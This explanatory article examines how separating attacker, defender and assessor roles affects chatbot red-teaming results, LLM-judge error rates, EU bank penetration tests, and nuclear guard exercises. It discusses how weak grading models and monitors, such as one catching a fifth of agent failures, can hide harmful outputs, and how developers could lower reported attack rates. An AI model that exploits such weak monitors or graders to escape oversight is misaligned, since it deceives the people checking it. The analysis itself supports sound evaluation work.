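# Separation of attacker, defender and assessor roles in AI safety evaluation and security testing

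## The three roles and the ways they can be separated

Security tests and AI safety evaluations both try to make a system fail. A tester tries to break into a company's network, or to get harmful help from a chatbot, and someone records how often the attempts succeed. Companies use the results to decide what to repair and when to release a product, and outsiders use them to decide how far to trust it. Each test involves attacking the system, defending it, and judging the outcome. Role separation means giving these three jobs to parties that do not depend on one another. Network security and financial audit have long had rules about it. For AI developers, the question of whether to separate the roles takes a newer form, because they can now assign all three jobs to language models they train themselves.

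The attacker, or red team, is the person, team or model that tries to make the tested system fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds in its glossary that a red team acts with permission and imitates a potential adversary. The defender, or blue team, is the person, team or model whose protection or behaviour is being tested. In a network exercise, the defenders are the staff who watch for intruders and respond to them. In a chatbot test, the defender is the chatbot and any filters around it.

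The assessor decides what counts as a failure and reports the result. In a network exercise, a white team does this. According to NIST's *White Team* entry, it referees the contest, helps to choose the metrics, scores the teams and circulates the findings. The colour names have more than one meaning, however. "White team" can also mean the few insiders who know about an unannounced attack in advance, a group better called the control team. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* also defines "blue team" as specialists who examine a customer's network and recommend repairs, which is closer to assessing than to defending.

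How failure is defined matters as much as how often it is counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-read ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether chatbots would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, so most of those "successes" may not have broken OpenAI's rules.

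Besides the attacker, defender and assessor, a fourth party commissions and pays for the test. It may be the defender's own management, a customer or a public authority. This party can set the scope, choose the testers, and decide when the work stops and who reads the report.

Suppose a company has built a chatbot for the public, and its board wants to know how often a determined user could get it to write a phishing message, which tricks the reader into giving up a password. The attacker sends 1,000 requests, some plain and some disguised, and the chatbot answers them. The assessor marks each answer as harmful or harmless and reports the share that are harmful, called the attack success rate.

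### What can be kept apart

The most visible way to separate the roles is to give them to different people. An engineer who writes the disguised requests and also grades the chatbot's answers has a reason to count a doubtful answer as a successful attack. If she trained the chatbot to refuse, she has a reason to count the same answer as a refusal. Using different people removes only this kind of conflict of interest within one person.

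People in different roles may still have the same employer, and therefore the same launch date. In the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a committee that reviewed the software of NASA's Space Shuttle warned that software checkers who work beside the developers, under the same manager, face peer pressure and may approve a faulty group decision without noticing.

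Even an outside firm can depend on its client for income. The committee therefore wanted someone outside the organisation that develops the system to control the checkers' budget, because managers inside it could divert the money or use it as pressure. In its catalogue of security controls, NIST likewise tells officials to consider whether a system's owners are directly involved in contracting the assessors or can otherwise influence their impartiality.

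The three roles can also share information or withhold it from one another. If the chatbot's developers see the 1,000 requests beforehand, they can train it to refuse those requests and little else. If the assessor knows which answers came from the new version, that may bias the grading. Sharing tools is also a risk, because a fault in a common tool can mask a fault in the software. The Shuttle committee therefore asked checkers to use their own testing tools and, where sharing was unavoidable, to run extra tests on the shared ones.

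When models fill the roles, it is also necessary to separate their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and their training signal (the feedback that changes those numbers). If a company uses one model as both chatbot and grader, the two share the same blind spots. Using two models separates the weights, but if the company trains the chatbot on the grader's verdicts, the chatbot still learns whatever the grader rewards. Closed-loop methods such as TriPlay-RL go further and train attacker, defender and evaluator models together in one process.

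The attacker and assessor roles can easily overlap even when they use separate models, as in an attack method that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Its inventors drew 392 answers from a chatbot for each harmful request. One model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and another judged whether it counted as a success. The inventors had trained both models in the same way, on different examples from the same source. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, letting the judge itself pick the answer made only a modest difference. The attacker was therefore selecting answers by a standard very close to the assessor's, mistakes included.

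The roles in a test can thus be separate in one sense and merged in another. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managed independently of the Shuttle programme, since it reported to the centre's director, but the programme provided part of its funding for this work. In the US Navy, one laboratory wrote the software for Trident submarines and another checked it. The National Academies committee counted the two as independent in technical work, management and finance, although both belonged to the Navy. NASA later adopted a similar arrangement across the agency. Its *SWE-141*, a requirement in an earlier edition of its software handbook, requires selected projects to use the agency's own verification facility, which NASA funds and manages separately from the project under review.

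The committee found four arrangements in common use, described here roughly from most to least independent. In the first, an outside team reports to a part of the customer's organisation that is not directly involved in development. In the second, separate companies build and check the software, but the same office directs and funds both. In the third, the developer's own company checks the software under a different line of management. In the fourth, the checkers answer to the developers' manager and use the developers' checklists, and any independence depends on their personal integrity.

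Companies that hire outsiders still have to decide how to divide the roles. Mani (2022), in *Strengthening Cybersecurity With Red Team Engagements*, observes that in-house red teaming may disappoint and advises companies to hire an independent consultant. But the consultant then sets the scope with the client, runs the attack and writes the report, so the attacker and defender have different employers but the attacker is also the assessor. Tests of European banks divide the work more finely, among five teams, according to the European Central Bank's *What is TIBER-EU?*. For the chatbot, a company might hire an outside laboratory that shares no staff with it, pay the laboratory directly, and lend it the grading model that helped to train the chatbot. The roles would then be separated by people and employer, but not by pay or training signal.

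Role separation in testing is easily confused with segregation of duties, which divides power so that one person cannot commit a fraud and conceal it alone. NIST gives the example that security staff who control access to a system should not also run its audit functions. Splitting these duties means that a wrongdoer needs an accomplice. Role separation in testing instead protects a measurement, which even honest people can spoil. The chatbot company could have three different managers approve the laboratory's invoice, approve the release and keep the logs. This would protect it well against fraud, but the borrowed grading model would still make the same errors.

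### Three explanations for one reported rate

A small calculation makes the value of separation more exact. The figures are an illustration and do not come from any real system. Let q be the true harm rate, meaning the share of attempts that really produce a harmful answer. Let s be the assessor's sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that the assessor flags, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that the assessor flags by mistake. The reported rate R is then

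R = q·s + (1 − q)·f

Suppose q is 20%, s is 0.9 and f is 0.01. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are harmful, and the assessor flags 180 of them. The other 800 are harmless, and the assessor wrongly flags 8. The report shows 188 failures, or 18.8%, which is close to the true rate of 20%.

If the assessor's sensitivity falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the assessor flags 20 of the 200 harmful answers and the same 8 harmless ones. The reported rate drops to 2.8%, although the chatbot is as dangerous as before. The report would also show 2.8% if the assessor kept its original sensitivity and q fell to about 2%. That fall in q could reflect a real improvement, with the developers having made the chatbot harder to fool, or the attacker may have sent weaker requests.

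| What happened | True harm rate q | Sensitivity s | False-alarm rate f | Reported rate R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 18.8% |
| Assessor got worse | 20% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.8% |
| Defender got better | about 2% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 2.8% |
| Attacker got weaker | about 2% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 2.8% |

A reader who sees only the 2.8% can't tell which of these happened. If the company's engineers write the requests, train the chatbot and grade the answers, they can bring the rate down in any of the three ways, only one of which makes the public safer. The basic case for separating the roles is that if other parties control the attack and the grading and hold both steady, the engineers can lower the rate only by improving the chatbot.

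Chouldechova and colleagues derive this relation for attack success rates, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive it for language models that grade other models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues trace the standard correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. They also show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.01, the judge overstates true rates below about 9% and understates those above it.

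Real graders can both miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, describes a scoring program that reported many successful attacks on a model. The program had checked only for a forbidden phrase, and most of the reported successes were refusals that repeated it. The study puts the sensitivity of such pattern-matching scorers at roughly 0.9 and their false-alarm rate at roughly 0.3. In the chatbot test, a scorer like that would report a 30% failure rate for a perfectly safe chatbot. If the true rate were 2%, it would report about 31%, and only about 6 in 100 flagged answers would be harmful.

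The opposite fault, missing real failures, is more reassuring and more harmful. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that monitored automated agents as they handled customers' transactions, and finds that it caught about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. The monitor was used for quality control, not safety testing, but the same statistical problem applies to both. A monitor with such low sensitivity may report almost no failures whatever the true rate is, so without independent human checks, a reader cannot use its report to put an upper limit on the real number.

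A grader's error rates can also shift from one system to another without anyone intending it. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from both. The judge is nevertheless expected to report a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These totals imply that it catches 76% of harmful answers from the first system and 90% from the second, with false-alarm rates of 16% and 30%, so the first system looks safer only because the judge's error rates differ. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which automated judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

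The attacker's effort has an equally large influence on published success rates, which often count a request as successful if any one of many attempts works. A request with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more varied. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 31% with a single attempt per request, but it used a different judge, so the comparison is rough. Repetition also makes false alarms more likely. If an assessor wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and the errors are independent, there is a 98% chance of at least one false success among 392 harmless answers.

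If s and f are known, the true rate is q = (R − f)/(s − f). To estimate s and f, someone has to label a sample of answers by hand and compare the labels with the assessor's verdicts. A good assessor requires only a modest number of labels. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 0.3 and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples bring the uncertainty range below ten percentage points. The correction is much less useful when the assessor is poor, because it divides by a small number, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable. In the chatbot example, an error of one percentage point in R moves the estimate of q by about 1.1 points when s is 0.9 and by about 11 points when s is 0.1.

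Sensitivity depends on the assessor's skill as well as independence, and separating the roles provides only independence. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) quotes DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. Discovery is usually taken to depend on competence, and reporting on independence. Sensitivity in the chatbot test combines the two in the same way. A compromised expert who recognises 90 of 100 harmful answers but reports only 10 has a sensitivity of 0.1, the same as an independent amateur who recognises only 10 and reports them all.

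Rajgopal and colleagues found both kinds of failure alleged in US enforcement actions and shareholder lawsuits against auditors. Insufficient evidence-gathering appeared in 200 cases and lack of independence from the client in 122. A case could contain several allegations, and most cases ended in settlement, so these are accusations, not proven faults. The two categories also overlap, since an auditor may gather too little evidence because the client prefers it. Still, the counts give little support to the idea that independence alone makes an auditor good.

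### What separation costs

Outsiders know less about the system than its developers do. A chatbot's developers would probably recognise odd but harmless behaviour that an outsider might record as a failure. The developers also know which parts they built in a hurry. The Shuttle committee, which favoured independence, acknowledged that a company's own checkers are more likely to know the software, need less time to learn it and cost less.

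Distance from the developers also slows repair. The US Air Force told the committee that independent checking had found errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that the mere presence of a capable outside team encouraged developers to work more carefully. But it had also found that findings took longer to arrive when the checkers were further from the developers' daily work. In the chatbot test, an attacker sitting beside the developers could show them a successful request within minutes, while an outside laboratory might report it only after the release.

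A second team also costs money, because it needs its own tools and time to learn the system. NASA rationed independent verification, and the earlier edition of its handbook required it only for human spaceflight, projects costing more than $1 billion over their lifetime, projects carrying significant radioactive material, and some cheaper missions of high importance. Other projects received it only if the agency's safety chief selected them. If a project qualified but missed out because funds were short, NASA expected it to pay for independent checking itself or obtain a waiver.

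NIST allows two less expensive compromises. An organisation too small to keep its assessors outside the system owner's chain of command can use an internal assessment if independent experts then review the results for completeness and accuracy. Organisations can also reuse assessments made by others, provided that these meet set requirements.

How much the roles should be separated depends on what the test is for. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red teaming aims to find examples of bad behaviour, not to measure how common it is. A phishing message written by the chatbot is evidence of a flaw no matter who obtained it, and working closely with the attacker helps developers fix that flaw. The drawbacks of separation are easier to justify when the company wants to publish how often the chatbot misbehaves, compare two versions of it, or claim that few such flaws remain.

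## How regulated penetration tests divide the roles

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. Most look for technical flaws in a single system. Since January 2025, EU law has also required many of the largest banks, insurers, exchanges and payment firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the real attackers most likely to threaten each institution. The testers may deceive staff as well as exploit software, and they attack the live systems that customers depend on.

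The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires these tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure, and the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains in more detail how to carry it out. Only the regulation is binding, but the two match closely because EU legislators required the regulation to follow TIBER-EU. Five parties take part in a test.

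| Party | Where its members work | Knows about the test beforehand? | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue team | The bank and its suppliers | No | How to detect and respond to the attack |
| Control team | Usually the bank, sometimes its suppliers | Yes | Scope, providers, scenarios and help for stuck testers |
| Threat intelligence provider | Always an outside company | Yes | Which attackers to imitate, and which scenarios to propose |
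| Red team testers | Usually an outside company | Yes | How to attack, and how serious each finding is |
| Test managers | A public authority | Yes | Whether to approve the scope, the plans and any changes |

### Preparing the attack

Suppose an authority selects a bank that processes payments for millions of customers. The authority notifies one contact person at the bank in writing. The bank then appoints a control team lead and has three months to submit a project plan, a code name for the test and a statement of whether it wants to use outside testers, its own testers, or both.

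The lead chooses the rest of the control team, and the authority must approve the choice. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the team as small as possible. The team needs people who understand the bank's business and computer systems, and a senior executive, such as the chief operating officer or chief information security officer, who can settle disputes. A bank may hire an outside lead if that person does not also work for the testers or the intelligence provider.

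Within six months of the notification, the control team must define the scope of the test in a document. The document lists the bank's critical functions, gives reasons for leaving any of them out, and sets "flags", the targets the testers will try to reach. For the payment system, a flag might be the ability to change the amount of a transfer. The bank's board approves the document first, and then the authority does. The flags largely determine what counts as a successful attack, so the bank proposes that definition and the authority, a public body, can reject it.

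The control team also hires the intelligence provider and the testers. The provider spends about four weeks collecting what a real attacker could learn about the bank, such as leaked passwords, exposed software and details employees have posted online. It then proposes attack scenarios, and the control team lead selects at least three after hearing from the testers and test managers. Under the European Commission's rules, the provider's report must include a scenario that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. The testers turn the selected scenarios into a detailed plan, which the control team and the authority must both approve.

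### Attacking in secret

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the blue team does not know it is a test. The European Commission explains that defenders who expected an attack would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result. Only the control team, the board, the authority and the two outside providers may know about the test, and only as much as their work requires. The ECB advises banks to use a code name when asking testing companies for a quotation, because the cybersecurity profession is small and a tester may have friends on the blue team.

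The control team has to follow the blue team's reactions without revealing why. If the blue team notices an intruder, it will treat the intrusion as a real crime and alert senior colleagues. The ECB wants the control team to let this happen, since the test is also meant to show how the bank responds. The control team should intervene only when the response could cause real damage or involve outsiders, such as when the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or call the police. It can also invent a cover story, such as a routine local penetration test, to explain what the blue team has seen.

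Testers report to the control team and the test managers at least once a week. They may get stuck because the bank is well defended or because they run out of time. Unlike real criminals, they cannot spend months preparing or break the law. The control team may therefore give them a "leg-up", such as a user account on the internal network or information about a target system. The ECB advises against leg-ups that hand over a flag or switch off a security control. The testers describe the leg-ups they may need in their plan, and the control team and the test managers must approve any additions.

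Leg-ups let testers examine defences they might not otherwise reach. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into the bank's network and, once inside, a 50% chance of reaching the payment system, which makes the chance of doing both 5%. Without leg-ups, most tests of this bank would stop at the outer defences, and the testers would learn nothing about the weak interior. But a flag reached with a leg-up does not show that an outsider could have reached it unaided, so testers have to record every leg-up in their report.

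### Learning from the attack

When the attack ends, the control team lead tells the blue team that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to write a report listing the flags they reached and missed, the methods that worked and failed, and the severity of each weakness. The blue team then has until ten weeks after the end of the attack to write its own report, which matches each step of the attack with what the team detected at the time.

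Within the same ten weeks, the two teams meet to replay the attack step by step. They also hold a purple teaming exercise, in which attackers and defenders work together openly. They might discuss other routes the testers could have taken, or try an attack the testers had no time to complete. Once the authority has confirmed that both teams' reports contain the required information, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs.

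The bank does not pass or fail the test. The ECB describes the test as a way to learn about strengths and weaknesses, and warns that it provides a snapshot rather than a comprehensive assessment. Without a pass mark, the bank has less reason to cheat, but customers and investors also get no simple result for comparing banks.

At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the bank followed the rules for the test. Other European authorities can then accept the test, so an international bank doesn't have to repeat it in each country. The authority can refuse the attestation if the bank breaks the rules. The ECB's possible grounds for refusal include strong signs of foul play and a loss of secrecy. The bank may still finish such a test for its own benefit, but the result will have no official standing.

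The ECB's planning figures for the whole process add up to between 60 and 63 weeks, during which the control team lead would spend roughly 400 to 950 hours on the test. DORA normally requires a test every three years.

### Who judges the bank?

Several parties share the assessor's role. The bank proposes the flags and the authority approves them. The testers record which flags they reached and rate the weaknesses they found. The blue team, whose work is being tested, comments on those findings and gives its own explanation of why the attacks succeeded. The control team then writes the summary, which the authority approves and for which the bank's board is accountable.

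The test managers come closest to an outside assessor, but they mainly assess the test, not the bank. According to the ECB, they are independent of the control team and not accountable for the outcome. The attestation reflects this limited role. The European Commission requires it to include the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack, whether the bank used internal testers and which documents the authority examined. It does not have to include how many flags the testers reached or how many leg-ups they needed, so banks with very different results could receive nearly identical attestations.

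The bank has little room to bias some of the results in its summary. For example, both teams' logs should show whether a tester gained the power to alter a transfer. A biased assessor has more room to shift a count of harmful chatbot answers, because harm is much harder to determine. But the bank's summary also includes judgements about the severity and root cause of each weakness, and a bank might describe a serious design fault as one employee's mistake.

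The authority can catch some of this because its test managers receive the testers' weekly updates and full report, which they can compare with the bank's summary. They can also contact the testers directly. However, the testers send their report through the control team, and the bank chooses and hires the testers, much as companies choose and hire their auditors.

The control team's position within the bank can also create a conflict of interest. The ECB requires the team to work independently of the blue team, but suggests the chief information security officer as a possible senior member. At many companies, that officer is responsible for the defences being tested. The officer has the authority to stop a dangerous escalation, which a more distant colleague might lack, but also has a personal interest in a good result, even when the test is kept secret from the blue team.

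Some other countries give the authority a smaller role. *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks*, published by Malta's financial regulator (MFSA) in June 2026, finds that the British and Canadian schemes are most similar to TIBER-EU, partly because regulators oversee the tests. The schemes in Hong Kong and Singapore also use threat intelligence and simulated attacks, but regulators do not lead those tests in the same way.

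### How independent the testers must be

The intelligence provider must always come from outside the bank and its corporate group, so even when the bank uses its own staff as attackers, outsiders research the threats and propose the scenarios. The control team lead chooses among those scenarios but cannot pick only easy ones. Only one of the selected scenarios may depart from the known threats, and the authority must approve the provider's report.

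According to *Digital operational resilience testing*, published by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, significant banks (the large institutions that the ECB supervises directly) may use only external testers. Other institutions may use their own staff but must hire external testers for every third test. Since tests normally take place every three years, these institutions might face an external attack team only once every nine years.

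The European Commission explains in the introductory part of its regulation that a mixed team counts as internal, so a bank cannot meet its obligation to use external testers by adding one outsider to its own team. The ECB still recommends that an experienced outsider join any internal team, to bring a fresh view and help train the others.

Article 15 of the regulation sets detailed conditions for internal testers. The bank must have a written policy for managing them, with criteria for judging their competence and possible conflicts of interest. The team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the bank or its group's technology provider for the previous 12 months. The bank must make sure lending these people to the test does not weaken its normal defences. It must also disclose their use in its initial plan, the testers' report and the final summary.

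These conditions deal more with competence and disclosure than with independence. The 12-month rule probably stops banks from hiring outsiders for a few weeks and calling them employees. But it also ensures that the testers know their employer well, and the ECB warns that internal testers have an advantage because they know what the bank can detect. Article 15 does not directly forbid internal testers from working on the blue team. The ECB fills this gap in its framework by asking the bank to confirm that none of them belongs to an incident response team or would otherwise help the defenders during an incident.

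The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter for outside companies. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) defines a conflict as a risk that other services, past or present, could unduly influence the provider's professional judgement. A company that used to sell security services to the bank can take part only if it and the bank can show that the conflict has ended. Testers also may not work for an intelligence provider that is defending the bank at the same time. Without such rules, the same company could both defend a bank and test it, as happened at the sites where guard companies supplied their own mock attackers.

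One company may supply both the intelligence and the testers if it keeps the two teams separate. The intelligence staff may not report to the testing side, and the ECB adds that the testers may not unduly influence the intelligence report before they receive it. Otherwise the testers could steer the report towards attacks they already know how to perform. The ECB also strongly recommends changing providers for every test.

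The rules for the authority's own staff are weaker. If an authority has enough people and expertise, the European Commission strongly encourages it to choose test managers who are not also supervising the bank during the test. The Commission gives learning and confidentiality as reasons. A bank is likely to speak more openly about its weaknesses to someone who will not use them against it in the next inspection. But the recommendation appears only in the introduction to the regulation, not in its articles.

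The separation is also temporary. After the attack, the Commission wants test managers and supervisors to cooperate closely on the bank's summary and repair plan. For significant banks, test managers and supervisors may work for the same institution. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* places the central test team in the ECB's department for on-site inspections and lists the bank's regular supervisors among the parties involved in each test. The ECB can also assign a test to a team at a national authority, which would separate test managers from supervisors more.

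### The shortage of testers

Each of these rules reduces the number of companies a bank can hire. An external team must have a manager with at least five years of experience and two more testers with at least two years each, and the company must provide five references from earlier work. A bank that also avoids former suppliers and changes testers for every test may have few candidates left.

The industry complained about this before the rules took effect. In a July 2024 report quoted by the MFSA, the European Securities and Markets Authority wrote that respondents to a consultation were very concerned about the requirements, and that most considered them too strict for a market with so few providers. Respondents to such consultations often have an interest in looser rules, so the complaint alone is weak evidence. But the MFSA also cites a May 2026 Bank of Italy paper that found a shortage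 of skilled professionals and a concentrated market in Italy.

In exceptional circumstances, regulators allow a bank to hire a company that does not meet all the requirements if the bank takes steps to reduce the resulting risks and records them. The MFSA also suggests that companies could present experience from the British, Canadian, Hong Kong and Singaporean schemes as evidence of their skills, with authorities deciding case by case. This would enlarge the pool of eligible companies without reducing their independence. Relaxing the conflict-of-interest rules would also enlarge the pool, but it would weaken the separation that makes an outside test valuable.

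### Less demanding rules

Most organisations face much simpler requirements. In SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, control CA-2(1) calls for independent assessors to examine a system's protections, and CA-8(1) calls for an independent person or team to carry out penetration tests. NIST's standard controls for moderate-risk systems include CA-2(1) but not CA-8(1), while those for high-risk systems include both.

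In both cases, NIST defines independence as freedom from real or apparent conflicts of interest over the development, operation or management of the system. Assessors should not judge their own work or act as advocates for the organisation that hires them. They may belong to that organisation if they work in a sufficiently separate part of it. The two controls therefore separate the attacker and the assessor from the defender, but NIST does not require the penetration testers and the assessors to be different people.

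The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that handle payment card data, requires penetration tests at least once a year and after significant changes. A qualified employee may carry them out if they are organisationally independent, which in practice means having no part in running or maintaining the systems under test. The business must then fix any exploitable weaknesses found and repeat the test to confirm the fixes.

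Unlike TIBER-EU, PCI DSS includes a separate judgement of compliance. At large merchants, an accredited assessor usually reviews whether the business has met the standard, including its rules on penetration testing. Many smaller merchants complete a self-assessment questionnaire instead. An in-house tester at a large merchant may be less independent than a TIBER tester, but the assessor who gives the final verdict has a clearer duty to judge compliance.

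DORA sets a similar minimum for routine testing. According to the FMA, independent people inside or outside an institution may carry out these tests as long as the institution avoids conflicts of interest. DORA reserves the more elaborate division of roles for a small group of institutions whose failure could harm the wider financial system.

### When the teams work together

In purple teaming, the attackers explain their methods to the defenders and help them improve. In a TIBER test, this normally happens after the covert attack has ended. By then, the testers have recorded which flags they reached, and the blue team can no longer change how it responded. Relaxing the separation of roles at this stage therefore helps the bank with its repairs and does little harm to the measurement.

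The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) schedules the exercise close to the delivery of the two teams' final reports, and the bank writes its summary afterwards. The defenders could therefore still use the exercise to argue that a weakness was less serious than it looked. They cannot easily dispute the flags, which the testers have already recorded.

Cooperation is riskier when it begins during the attack. If the blue team discovers the test and the control team cannot otherwise keep it secret, the authority may allow "limited purple teaming". In one version, called catch-and-release, the defenders report each suspicious sign to the testers. If the testers confirm that they caused it, the defenders release the blocked account or machine and the attack continues. The test still shows whether the bank can spot particular techniques, but no longer shows how it would react to an unexpected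 intruder.

The ECB says that limited purple teaming should not become a way of relaxing the rules, and requires the test manager's approval. But the time spent on it counts towards the 12-week minimum, so a test can meet that requirement without 12 weeks of secrecy. The bank has to describe the purple teaming in its summary, but the attestation does not have to mention it, so an authority in another country would need to read the summary to learn that part of the test was not secret.

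### When the controllers hold back the attacker

The Millennium Challenge 2002 war game shows how a test can fail even when the attacker and defender are separate. The US Joint Forces Command ran it that July and August with computer simulations and thousands of live troops, at a cost of about $250 million. The blue force represented the United States. The red force, commanded by retired Marine Corps general Paul Van Riper, represented an adversary in the Persian Gulf region.

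Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier because the blue force could intercept radio messages. His surprise attack with missiles and small boats then destroyed much of the simulated blue fleet, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers restored the ships and continued the game. They later told the red force to expose some of its air defences to attack and restricted its fire on aircraft carrying blue troops. Van Riper stopped directing his force partway through and complained publicly that the controllers had scripted the outcome.

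Officials at the command denied rigging the game. They described it as an experiment with new ways of fighting, and said they needed to continue because the live troops were available for only a limited time. This is a reasonable argument for restoring the ships, since a game that ended after the first attack would have taught the participants little about later stages. But the command's own report later acknowledged that the controllers had constrained the red force so heavily that a blue victory was assured. The victory was therefore poor evidence that the new methods worked.

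The controllers belonged to the command that was developing those methods, so they were not neutral. Van Riper's independence protected the quality of the attack only until the controllers changed the rules. Their changes lowered the number of successful attacks without making the blue force stronger. A chatbot's reported failure rate would fall in the same way if its developers could forbid the most effective requests.

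A bank's control team has some of the same powers. It helps set the targets, can suspend the attack, and can give testers who are stuck some help, called a leg-up. Unlike the restrictions in Millennium Challenge, leg-ups help the attacker, so they are more likely to expose weaknesses than to hide them. The greater danger is that a control team refuses or delays them to protect the bank's reputation. The ECB tells control teams not to delay the test unduly.

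The bank also has less freedom than the controllers of the war game did. Under the European Commission's rules, the test managers must approve any change to the attack plan, and the bank's control team cannot end the attack unless the test managers, the testers and the intelligence provider agree. Both the testers' report and the bank's summary must list departures from the plan, so a test manager could see where the bank had held the testers back.

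## What happens when the defender also supplies the attacker

In a TIBER-EU test, an outside company that is helping to defend a bank cannot normally attack it as well. The argument for such a rule has three premises:

1. Defenders who choose the attacks know which attacks they built their defence to stop.
2. Defenders gain from a good score.
3. People who know which attacks will fail, and who gain when attacks fail, tend to choose those attacks.

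If these premises are all true, a defence will usually look stronger than it is when its owner supplies the attacks, but each premise has exceptions.

Knowing a defence can help a tester break it. An engineer who built a chatbot's filter may remember which kinds of request she had no time to cover, and could try those first. But she probably won't think to test kinds of request that didn't occur to her while building the filter.

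Whether defenders gain from a good score depends on who will see it. A company that tests a product privately before release has good reason to attack it hard, because criminals may otherwise find the flaws first. The incentive changes when the score goes to customers, a regulator, or peer reviewers.

A defender's motive can skew a test only if the defender also has some freedom to choose the attacks. Suppose a nuclear plant has ten routes to its control room, and mock attackers succeed 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% of the time on the other two. Testers who pick routes at random will succeed 20% of the time. Testers who avoid the two weak routes will report 5%, but real attackers who seek out those routes will succeed 80% of the time. This can happen even if nobody fakes a result and the assessor counts every attack correctly. The range of attacks can narrow in the same way in self-play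 training, when one model acts as both attacker and defender.

### Guards attacking guards

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at commercial nuclear plants with force-on-force exercises. A mock attack team tries to reach equipment that protects the reactor or the spent fuel, and the guards try to stop it. From 1991 to 2001, the industry staffed the attack teams. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), the teams could include guards from the plant under test, guards from other plants, and police officers.

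The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then ran trial versions. It found that the mock attackers did not always fight as well as a trained enemy would. The argument predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that guards train to defend, so they may have attacked badly even when they were trying to win.

The NRC then looked for better attackers. Industry representatives wanted to keep control of the attack teams. They worried that a single permanent team would become skilled enough to exceed the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attack a plant must withstand. The worry was reasonable, since a plant should not fail a test for losing to attackers it isn't required to defeat, but a defender who only wanted easier tests could make the same argument.

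The NRC estimated that it would need 40 new employees to run its own team. In December 2003, its commissioners decided instead to have the industry select a team and train it to NRC standards. The NRC's staff liked this option partly because the attackers would later return to their plants and teach other guards what they had learned.

The following June, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit watchdog, wrote to the NRC's chairman to protest and called the arrangement "a blatant conflict of interest". Another critic told the inspector general that a Wackenhut team could easily "throw" an exercise at a plant where the company supplied the guards.

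A manager at the NRC also wondered whether Wackenhut's attackers might be more aggressive at plants guarded by its competitors. Going easy on its own guards and attacking its competitors' guards harder would both make Wackenhut look better by comparison. A company that supplies both attackers and defenders can therefore make some scores too low as well as others too high.

Wells (2004) raised similar doubts in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO). He said the arrangement did not give confidence that the attackers would be independent and highly trained, or that they would try to find weaknesses.

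### What changed at the plants

The NRC answered the watchdog's letter by promising a clear separation of functions inside Wackenhut. The trade association then made three commitments. The manager of the attack team would report to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of its nuclear guard business. The team would recruit from all nuclear sites, including those guarded by competitors. No member would attack their home plant.

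These commitments reduced the conflict, but one company still did both jobs. About a third of the attackers came from other security firms, so most still came from Wackenhut. The trade association could check the recruitment and home-plant rules against team rosters, but it had to rely on the chief executive's word about who really gave the manager orders. The commitments were also voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them.

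The NRC itself chose the equipment the attackers would target, approved their plans, sent contractors to follow them during the exercise, and decided the result. For this reason, one commissioner saw no conflict of interest. Unlike the testers in the example above, Wackenhut could not choose the routes it expected its guards to defend. But it could still have attacked with less effort, which is harder for an observer to detect than a change of plan. An NRC official acknowledged that nobody could observe everything in an exercise.

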